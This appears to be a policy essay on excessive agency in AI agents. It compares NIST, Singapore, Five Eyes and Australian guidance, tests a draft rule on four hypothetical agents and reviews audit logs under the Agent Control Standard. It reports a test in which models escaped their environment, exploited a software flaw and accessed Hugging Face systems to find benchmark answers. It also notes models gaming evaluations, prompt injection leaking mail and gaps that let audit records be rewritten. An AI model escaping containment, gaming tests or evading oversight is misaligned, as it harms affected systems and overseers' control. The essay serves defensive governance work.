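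Some of NIST's suggested actions come closer to addressing excessive agency. NIST suggests that organisations consider whether an application's scope is narrow or broad when they identify its purpose, include third-party plugins when they document its impacts, and record who oversees each system. An inspector could use these records to look for excessive agency, but keeping them doesn't oblige anyone to remove an unneeded tool.

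The choice of topics partly explains the gap. NIST's working group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure. NIST also left out risks it considered speculative at the time.

### Singapore's two schemes

Singapore launched a framework specifically for agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. In MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government described it as the first of its kind.

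The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes two properties of an agent. *Action-space* is the range of actions the agent may take, and depends mainly on its tools and the systems they reach. *Autonomy* is the degree to which the agent decides when and how to act, and depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

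The action-space category combines OWASP's functionality and permissions. A single category is simpler but less useful to an engineer, who has to fix functionality and permissions in different places. Autonomy covers more than OWASP's third cause. For example, two mail assistants with the same approval step differ in autonomy if one follows a fixed procedure and the other makes its own plan.

IMDA cites Feng and colleagues for its levels of human involvement but uses four levels instead of five. It leaves out the user's role as consultant and gives the collaborator the consultant's power to pause the agent and request changes.

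In IMDA's risk assessment, write access and irreversible actions increase the impact of a failure, while autonomy increases its likelihood, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. IMDA doesn't set weights or a maximum score, so each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

The practical advice is close to OWASP's. An agent should get only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a coding assistant that already has current documentation may not need web search. The agent should need human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Including unusual actions is a useful addition because a summariser that suddenly tried to send a message would need approval even if nobody had classified sending as high-impact.

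IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* (2026), the update drew on feedback from over 60 organisations and added a discussion of risks that arise when many agents interact. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) mentions new case studies and best practices, including some on third-party agents and automation bias.

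For more detailed controls, IMDA refers organisations to a scheme from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Khoo, Foo and Lee describe the scheme in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. It starts from what an agent can do, such as running code or making payments. They chose capabilities over tools because one tool, such as GitHub's connector, can allow many kinds of action, while several search tools may all do the same thing.

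A team applies the scheme in five steps:

1. It lists the agent's capabilities, along with its components and design.
2. It looks up the risks attached to each in a shared register.
3. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. It keeps the risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scores.
5. It adopts or adapts the controls listed for those risks.

In a worked example, 38 risks apply to a research agent that searches the web. Ten of them reach the thresholds, and these come with 17 controls. For a more powerful agent that writes and deploys web applications, 48 risks apply and 25 reach the thresholds.

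Part of this difference comes from the companies' thresholds. The first uses 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, while the second uses 3 for both. A risk that scores 3 on both therefore requires controls at the second company but not at the first. This variation is reasonable for internal governance, but a law based on the scheme would have to specify the thresholds.

The scheme has one clear advantage over OWASP's first two categories as a model for legislation. More capabilities bring more risks and controls even if the agent's job requires every capability, so a developer gains nothing by describing the job more broadly. Khoo and colleagues cite OWASP's work on threats to agents, but they think this kind of threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone could attack a system, is too complex for developers without security training.

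### NIST's questions about agents

NIST returned to the subject in 2026, mostly by asking for advice. In January, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on securing agents. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the center also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

A separate NIST project concerns how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) requested comments by 2 April on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Among other questions, they asked how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". Answering this requires determining N, the set of permissions the agent needs, which is not fixed for open-ended work.

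They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see it. An employee might be allowed to see each of three documents but not a conclusion the agent draws from those three and a fourth.

The planned result is a practice guide with example systems built from commercially available products. The project covers agents inside businesses, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software. It initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a gym decide what a customer's agent may do on its booking site.

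Judging by NIST's questions, the subject was still quite unsettled in early 2026. A law that simply required "least privilege for agents" at that time would have imposed a standard that the government's own specialists were still asking how to apply.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Six agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Two are from the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK contributed one each. The guidance is for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it gives separate advice on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents.

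The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners don't use the term "excessive agency", but they recommend OWASP's work as a source for threat modelling. They also caution that OWASP's 2025 LLM list focuses on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. This criticism is fair for the list as a whole but less so for excessive agency, which OWASP defines by what an application can do. The agencies' reading list also includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

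Their five risk groups overlap only partly with OWASP's three causes.

| Five Eyes group | Main contents | Closest OWASP cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | Too much access, stolen or faked agent identities, confused deputies | Excessive permissions |
| Design and configuration | Overprivileged third-party components, outdated permission checks, poor separation between systems | Parts of excessive functionality and excessive permissions |
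| Behavior | Loopholes, deception, unforeseen abilities, manipulation by attackers | None; OWASP treats these as possible triggers |
| Structural | Failures that spread between agents, malicious tools, insecure messages | None |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions, unusable logs, inaccurate output | None |

The agencies keep the **excessive permissions** category almost unchanged but give it a confusing name, "privilege compromise". They use the term when an agent gains more access than its function requires, even if the cause is a careless setting and no attacker is involved. Their examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They add that an agent should lose elevated rights as soon as it finishes the subtask that needed them, and should receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it is about to take them.

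**Excessive functionality** is no longer a separate category. One remedy is a list of approved tools that the organisation regularly checks for security. But a secure tool can still be unnecessary, so the mail tool with the send function could be approved. The agencies also say that an agent should have only the privileges its task requires. This rule would exclude the send function if access to a tool counts as a privilege, which it probably does, because the agencies include "permissions to interact with tools" among an agent's privileges.

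**Excessive autonomy** isn't a risk group either, but the guidance addresses it through remedies, chiefly human approval for high-impact actions. The agencies also advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of low-value tasks. This resembles OWASP's principle of least agency, which allows autonomy only where the task justifies it.

CISA's announcement (2026) blurs the distinction between autonomy and permissions. It recommends "limiting agent autonomy" by not granting agents broad access, which in OWASP's terms limits permissions. An agent confined to one folder can still work there unsupervised for a year, so a legislature that copied CISA's wording might restrict access and wrongly believe it had limited autonomy.

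The last three groups in the table are mostly additions to OWASP's categories. OWASP considers what an application could do if its model malfunctioned for any reason. The agencies also want organisations to examine how the model tends to behave, for example whether it exploits loopholes or acts differently during an evaluation. Organisations could then distinguish between two agents with identical permissions, which they cannot do using OWASP's categories.

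Structural risks come from connections between components. In the agencies' scenario, agents keep passing unclear subtasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, others accept it as true, and one chooses a malicious tool that compromises another agent. Checking each component separately would not be enough to find these risks, as with dangerous combinations of permissions. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions as well as faulty parts.

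Accountability risks concern what happens after a failure. Several agents might each handle part of a payment, all within their permitted scope, and still produce a wrong result that nobody can trace to one of them. That system might not be excessive under any of OWASP's categories. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies, but don't suggest who should bear it.

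### "Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks"

The strictest advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should never grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

Read literally, the second rule would exclude much of what companies want agents to do, because even an email summariser handles sensitive data. But the agencies' example of excessive access is an email assistant that can write to *any* inbox, which implies that an assistant with narrower access could be acceptable.

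The rest of the guidance is also hard to reconcile with a literal reading. For example, the agencies explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should rarely take. In their conclusion, they advise organisations to deploy agents step by step, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which, unlike "only", allows riskier work later. The agencies most plausibly mean that organisations should stay with low-risk tasks until security practices and standards mature, but they don't specify how anyone would know when that had happened.

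An organisation that wanted to show compliance could build a file from controls that the agencies recommend elsewhere.

| Advice | Evidence the organisation could keep | What would remain disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No broad or unrestricted access | A register of agents, each account's current rights, and the task that justifies each right | How much access is "broad" |
| Only low-risk tasks | A rating of each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility | Where low risk ends |
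| Only non-sensitive tasks | A list of the data each agent can reach, with its sensitivity | Whether a single inbox is sensitive |
| No drift into riskier work | Logs of changes to tools, rights and approval settings | Whether a new use of an old right counts as drift |

The second column consists mostly of ordinary records. For a mail summariser, the organisation could show that the assistant has one read-only login to one mailbox, makes no outgoing web requests and keeps no memory between sessions. It could add the results of a test of whether hostile emails could make the assistant leak data. A reasonable reviewer would probably accept that the access was narrow, but whether the task was non-sensitive would still depend on whose inbox it was.

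A general office assistant would be much harder to defend. Its register might list 30 rights, each with a sensible justification, and the agent would still have broad access. The agencies' rule is stricter than least privilege because "never" allows no exception for broad access that a task needs. This makes the rule more promising than OWASP's categories as a cap on an agent's total power, but a court could not apply it until "broad" was defined.

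The agencies also set up no certificate, audit or reporting duty that would require the organisation to show the file to anyone. The organisation could still use it to reassure a customer or to defend itself after an accident.

### Australia's advice of July 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed the subject again on 24 July, after an OpenAI test went further than planned. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards to test the hacking ability of a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark. The models looked for the benchmark's solution outside their test environment. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, then connected to the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models.

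The directorate repeated the main advice from May, including minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and isolation of agents from other systems. However, it softened the rule on low-risk tasks, saying that organisations should begin with "lower-risk use cases" and then expand an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as their confidence and safeguards improve. This supports reading the May text as advice on where to start.

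Minimal permissions alone would not have prevented the incident, because the models obtained internet access that nobody meant to give them. Isolation addresses the problem more directly, but OpenAI's test environment was already meant to confine the models. The incident therefore supports the agencies' advice to use several overlapping controls and regularly test whether agents can get past them.

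### From a voluntary list to a legal duty

A voluntary list can become binding without legislation. OWASP's older list of web risks did so partly through the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, which pointed developers to OWASP's guidance on common web vulnerabilities. Card companies and banks impose the standard by contract, so a shop must comply to take cards. Nevada also wrote compliance with the standard into state law for businesses that accept cards.

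A list can also matter legally under laws that require "reasonable" or "appropriate" security without specifying the measures. After a breach, a claimant can argue that the company ignored a danger on a well-known list even though a fix was cheap. The list is then evidence of what a careful company would have known, though it isn't law. The company can reply that the item didn't apply to its system or that it had other protection.

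Public agencies now cite OWASP's lists and guides in their guidance on agents, but none of the main documents requires anyone to follow them.

| Document | Relation to OWASP | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | No separate risk for excessive agency | Voluntary |
| IMDA's framework (January 2026) | Own scheme; cites OWASP's guides to agent threats but not the LLM list | Nonbinding |
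| GovTech's scheme (2026) | Own scheme; cites OWASP's paper on agent threats | None by itself; an organisation can adopt it |
| NIST's identity paper (February 2026) | Does not mention OWASP; asks how to apply least privilege | Request for comments |
| Five Eyes guidance (May 2026) | Own scheme; cites the LLM and agentic lists | Advice only |

The Five Eyes agencies say their guidance isn't legal advice and they accept no liability for reliance on it. JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) calls Singapore's framework nonbinding but influential, and advises organisations to limit agents' privileges and prepare for regulatory scrutiny.

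Organisations are likely to start writing this guidance into contracts. IMDA advises them to agree security arrangements with their suppliers, and to restrict an agent's use if the product lacks controls such as narrowly scoped keys or logs of tool calls. A large customer could make the Five Eyes recommendations a condition of purchase, and its suppliers would have to meet them even though no law required it.

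The Five Eyes agencies refer readers to the UK government's code of practice for the cyber security of AI and to baseline requirements from ETSI, a European standards body. The UK code is voluntary, and a technical standard normally binds a company only if a law or contract adopts it.

In the EU, existing law may matter sooner, because the GDPR already requires security appropriate to the risk when an agent handles personal data. Inside Global Tech reports that France's CNIL has published a note on agentic AI and data protection. The CNIL enforces the GDPR, so companies have more reason to heed its views than those of an agency that can only advise.

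A claimant in a mailbox theft case could already cite the Five Eyes guidance, in which six government agencies warned about email assistants with too much access. The claimant could also argue that a read-only login would have taken very little effort to set up. This argument would be strong if the assistant was only meant to summarise mail and someone had forgotten to remove its send function, but weaker if its job included sending mail.

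## A draft rule tried on four agents

A legislature that wanted a binding duty could condense OWASP's three categories into one sentence. The following sentence is only an illustration and does not come from any bill:

> A deployer may not run an agent that has functions or permissions its stated purpose does not need, or that takes high-impact actions without a person's approval.

The first half covers excessive functionality and excessive permissions, and the second covers excessive autonomy. Like OWASP's text, it leaves "high-impact" undefined.

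A usable legal criterion should pass five tests:

1. **Agreement:** two careful inspectors who examine the same agent reach the same verdict.
2. **Verifiability:** an outsider can check the facts without taking the company's word for them.
3. **Predictability:** a company can tell before release whether its agent complies.
4. **Fit:** agents that break the rule are generally more dangerous than agents that comply.
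5. **Resistance to evasion:** a company cannot escape the rule with changes that leave the agent just as dangerous.

The first and third tests can give different results. If one authority publishes its decisions, companies may learn to predict them even where two inspectors starting afresh would disagree.

### Which systems the rule would cover

The rule also needs a definition of "agent". A California senate bill, SB 1106, went through two versions of one in a few weeks. The first covered only AI that was "stochastic", meaning its output is partly random, and that could pursue multistep goals, act through means such as tools or purchases, and reach outside its own or its user's network or shell.

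The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1106* (2026), called this definition "neither simple nor broad" and argued that companies must be able to tell whether a law covers them. It quotes the Center for AI and Digital Policy's objection that an agent could carry out tasks and use outside services by itself but fall outside the definition because it lacked the third ability.

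The replacement covers a system that breaks "multistep or abstract goals" into tasks by itself, adjusts its behavior without waiting for the user's instruction or consent, and can act in the world. Its examples of such actions end with "operating outside its own", with no noun after "own", and the noun was still missing in the amended bill reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026). The Assembly's Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026.

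The bill would only have made state bodies list such systems and consider their risks, so a gap in the definition would have done little harm, but it would matter more in a prohibition. A mail summariser probably isn't an agent under the replacement definition, because it doesn't break a goal into tasks. It might also fall outside the definition in guidelines that Chinese authorities issued in May 2026. China's State Council gives that definition as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", and a summariser may have no memory between sessions. The verdicts below therefore assume a wider definition, under which an agent is any application whose model chooses and carries out actions through tools.

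### The four agents

- **The mail summariser** has the stated purpose of summarising its owner's incoming mail. It can list, read and send messages, and its login allows all three. It runs for a few minutes each morning and has never sent anything.
- **The coding agent** fixes reported bugs in a company's online shop. It has a shell in an isolated environment that contains the shop's code, and an internet connection for downloading software packages. It works for up to five hours a night without asking anyone, and a developer reviews its changes before they go live.
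- **The purchasing agent** reorders office supplies from two approved suppliers, using a card that works only there. The card issuer enforces limits of €500 per order and €2,000 per month, and the agent doesn't ask for approval below them. It runs for a few minutes each evening.
- **The general assistant** does whatever its user asks. It has access to mail, files, a browser, a shell and a payment card. It asks before paying for or deleting anything, but not before sending a message.

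| Agent | Unneeded functions | Unneeded permissions | Unapproved high-impact actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail summariser | Breach (send) | Breach (login can send) | No breach so far |
| Coding agent | Disputed (shell) | Disputed (internet connection) | Disputed (commands run at night) |
| Purchasing agent | No breach | No breach | Disputed (orders below the limit) |
| General assistant | No breach | No breach | Disputed (messages) |

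The rule works well on the summariser's send function. Inspectors would agree on the verdict, the company could have predicted it, and the fix is easy. The last column is less satisfactory because the rule applies to actions an agent takes, and the summariser's first unapproved message might be the one that leaks the mailbox. If the rule covered actions an agent *can* take, the summariser would already be in breach, but so would almost any agent with a shell.

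Inspectors would disagree most about the coding agent. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools "where possible". One inspector might say that fixing bugs means reading files, editing them and running tests, so three narrow tools would be enough. Another might answer that some bugs can be found only with a command nobody listed in advance.

They could test this by giving the agent the narrow tools and last year's bugs. Suppose it fixes 90 out of 100, and would fix 95 with a shell. The inspectors agree on the facts but still have to decide whether fixing five more bugs makes a shell necessary. The internet connection raises the same problem, because the company could run its own store of approved packages instead, at some cost. The draft rule doesn't specify how much worse or more expensive an alternative may be.

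The developer's morning review doesn't settle the last column either, because it covers changes to the shop's code but not a command that uploaded that code to another server overnight.

The dispute over the purchasing agent is about what counts as approval. One inspector might say that every order spends money and is hard to reverse, so even a €12 order of pens needs its own approval. The other might say that the owner approved all small orders in advance by setting the limit. The Chinese guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates, call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for users, decisions that need a user's authorisation and decisions an agent may take itself. They don't assign particular decisions to these categories, and a limit set in advance could count as authorisation.

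A user's request can also look like approval. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. If the hotel accepts bookings by email and takes payment on arrival, the general assistant would book without asking. One inspector could say the user approved the booking by requesting it, and the other could say the user approved a hotel but not that price.

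Five of the twelve verdicts are disputed, so the rule does poorly on agreement and predictability. It does worse on fit, because the only clear breaches are the summariser's, while the general assistant, which has the most varied powers, passes the first two columns without dispute.

### Three ways round the rule

**A broader purpose.** The summariser's developer can add "and handle routine correspondence" to the product description, and both breaches disappear.

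A bill in the US Senate contains a partial remedy. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let people appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms. Such an agent could use personal data only as "reasonably necessary to provide the services the user has delegated", so the limit depends on what the user delegated rather than how the provider describes the product. No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive this duty. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 and that it is pending in committee.

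The clause covers data, so a legislator would have to extend it to functions and permissions. It also wouldn't help much with a user who delegates everything. The June draft defines the agents it covers as authorised in a "scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent with unlimited scope might therefore fall outside the definition, in which case it would lose the right of access to platforms, and the duties might not apply to it either.

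The developer can split the summariser into two agents. One reads and summarises mail, and the other's stated purpose is to send whatever messages the first passes to it. Neither has an unneeded function, but a hostile email can still lead the pair to leak the mailbox. Splitting also multiplies limits, so ten purchasing agents with a monthly limit of €2,000 each can spend €20,000 a month.

To prevent this, a rule has to judge connected agents together. California's first definition covered AI that had the listed abilities "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". The replacement dropped those words, though it still covers systems that delegate tasks. Warner's draft would forbid an agent to pass on its authority without the user's express and specific authorisation, and would give the recipient the same duties. But it describes the recipient as an "entity, agent,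 or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", so a company could arguably still divide the work among its own agents.

The coding agent's deployer could show a developer one button each evening that approves everything the agent will do overnight. This arguably satisfies the draft rule, although the developer cannot know what they are approving. Even with separate prompts, reviewers might approve requests without reading them, so the rule would have to require proof that they catch dangerous requests planted as tests.

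California's replacement definition covers systems that adjust their behavior "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent", so a developer could argue that an agent with a button isn't agentic at all, because it waits for a click.

### Rules that ignore purpose

Legislators could avoid most arguments about need with absolute limits, which apply whatever an agent is for. Four examples, with invented thresholds, are:

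- No agent may have a shell.
- No agent may combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out.
- No agent may work for more than an hour without a person checking on it.
- No agent may spend more than €1,000 a month without approval of each further payment.

| Agent | No shell | No dangerous combination | One hour | €1,000 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
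| Mail summariser | Allowed | Barred until the developer removes send | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coding agent | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| Purchasing agent | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Barred at its present limit |
| General assistant | Barred | Barred | Barred for longer tasks | Allowed, because it asks before paying |

Only one of these sixteen verdicts, on the purchasing agent, is disputed. The agent reads suppliers' pages and sends orders to the suppliers, and inspectors could disagree about whether those pages are untrusted or the order history is private. A company could predict the other fifteen verdicts, and describing the product more broadly would not change them.

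**The ban on shells** is easy to check, but it stops the coding agent, which works in isolation and has its changes reviewed by a developer. A company could also comply by replacing the shell with a "run tests" tool that fails to block other commands. Lists also go out of date. The Center for AI and Digital Policy warned that criteria such as network access and purchases were too narrow or likely to become outdated, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prefers definitions based on "what a system does, rather than how it does it".

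A fixed list also cannot account for what an agent has just done. In Microsoft's example, a token (a login credential) for the messaging service Slack is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

**The ban on a combination** handles that example better and also covers the summariser's send function. But it forbids an assistant that answers customers' emails, however carefully the developer has built it.

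**The time limit** is the only one of the four that directly restricts how long an agent acts unsupervised. But duration is a poor measure of danger, because an agent can steal a mailbox's contents in seconds and spend hours fixing bugs overnight. Unless the limit covers the whole task, a deployer could also restart the agent every hour and get 24 permitted sessions a day. If one click counts as "checking", a person could again approve the agent's work without reading it.

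**The spending limit** is the easiest to verify, since a card issuer can enforce it and produce a statement. It covers only harm that involves a payment. No single figure suits everybody, since €1,000 a month may be too little for an airline's purchasing department and far too much for a pensioner. The limit should apply to the combined spending of each deployer's agents, or a deployer could evade it by splitting purchases among several agents.

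Warner's draft would let the Federal Trade Commission define the "authorized scope of delegated access" for specific commercial settings, so shopping agents and banking agents could have different permissions. These limits would suit each use somewhat better than a single rule, but companies wouldn't know what they may build until the Commission decided.

### What the Agent Control Standard would let an inspector check

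Either kind of rule needs evidence of what an agent had and did. The Agent Control Standard specifies how an agent's software reports its steps to a separate program, called a guardian, that can intervene. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and sells products of this kind. OWASP announced in September that the standard had joined its generative AI project. The standard is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials.

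Before a tool call, the agent's software pauses at a "hook" and sends the guardian the details. The guardian can then allow, deny, modify, ask about or defer the call. In one example from the documentation for OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard* (since renamed), the guardian refuses a request for 1,000 images because it would exceed a $50 limit. In another, an agent tries to fetch every customer's full record, and the guardian cuts the query to the names and identifiers of 100 customers.

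All compliant systems must implement a small core, and everything else is optional. An inspector could get the following evidence for the rules above:

| Fact to check | Available record | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | Inventory of tools (optional) | Tracking changes during a session is a further option |
| Permissions | A capability label for each tool, such as "network.egress" (optional) | Not the rights of the tool's login |
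| Purpose | Statement of intent for the session (optional) | It may be as vague as the user's request |
| Approval | The guardian's decisions (optional as event logs) | The company's policy decides when to ask |
| Running time | Time of each request (core) | Not whether anyone was watching |

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims to show what agents "can access", but for each tool it requires only an identifier, name, version, provider and capability. The inventory would therefore list the summariser's send function, but an inspector would still have to check the mail account to see whether the summariser's login could send.

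The labels are more useful for checking absolute limits. An inspector could search for "process.execute" to find a shell, or for a set of labels that forms a barred combination. No label records whether a function is necessary, so the labels would give both sides of the dispute over the coding agent better evidence but would not settle it. The records are also incomplete when an agent uses a shell. If the agent runs a script, the hook can show the command that started it without showing everything the script did.

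The core does make records harder to alter. It links entries through hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Each fingerprint depends on the earlier entries, so if somebody changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. But the core doesn't require a fingerprint of each request's contents. A company could leave the entry for a sent message intact and change the recipient's address in its separate copy of the request, and the fingerprints would still match. An optional audit profile closes this gap.

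The core doesn't require digital signatures either. Anyone can compute the fingerprints, so a company that controls the whole record could rewrite an entry and recompute the fingerprints from there on. Signatures help little if the company also holds the signing key. An inspector could rely on the chain only if the company had regularly given the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

A legislator would therefore have to name the optional parts that a regulated agent must use, and also require that outside deposit. Warner's draft imposes a simpler duty. Agents must keep "real-time records" of their actions and show them to the user on request, except for records the user has told the agent to delete. This exception protects the user's privacy, but it would also let a user erase evidence that an agent had harmed a stranger on the user's behalf.
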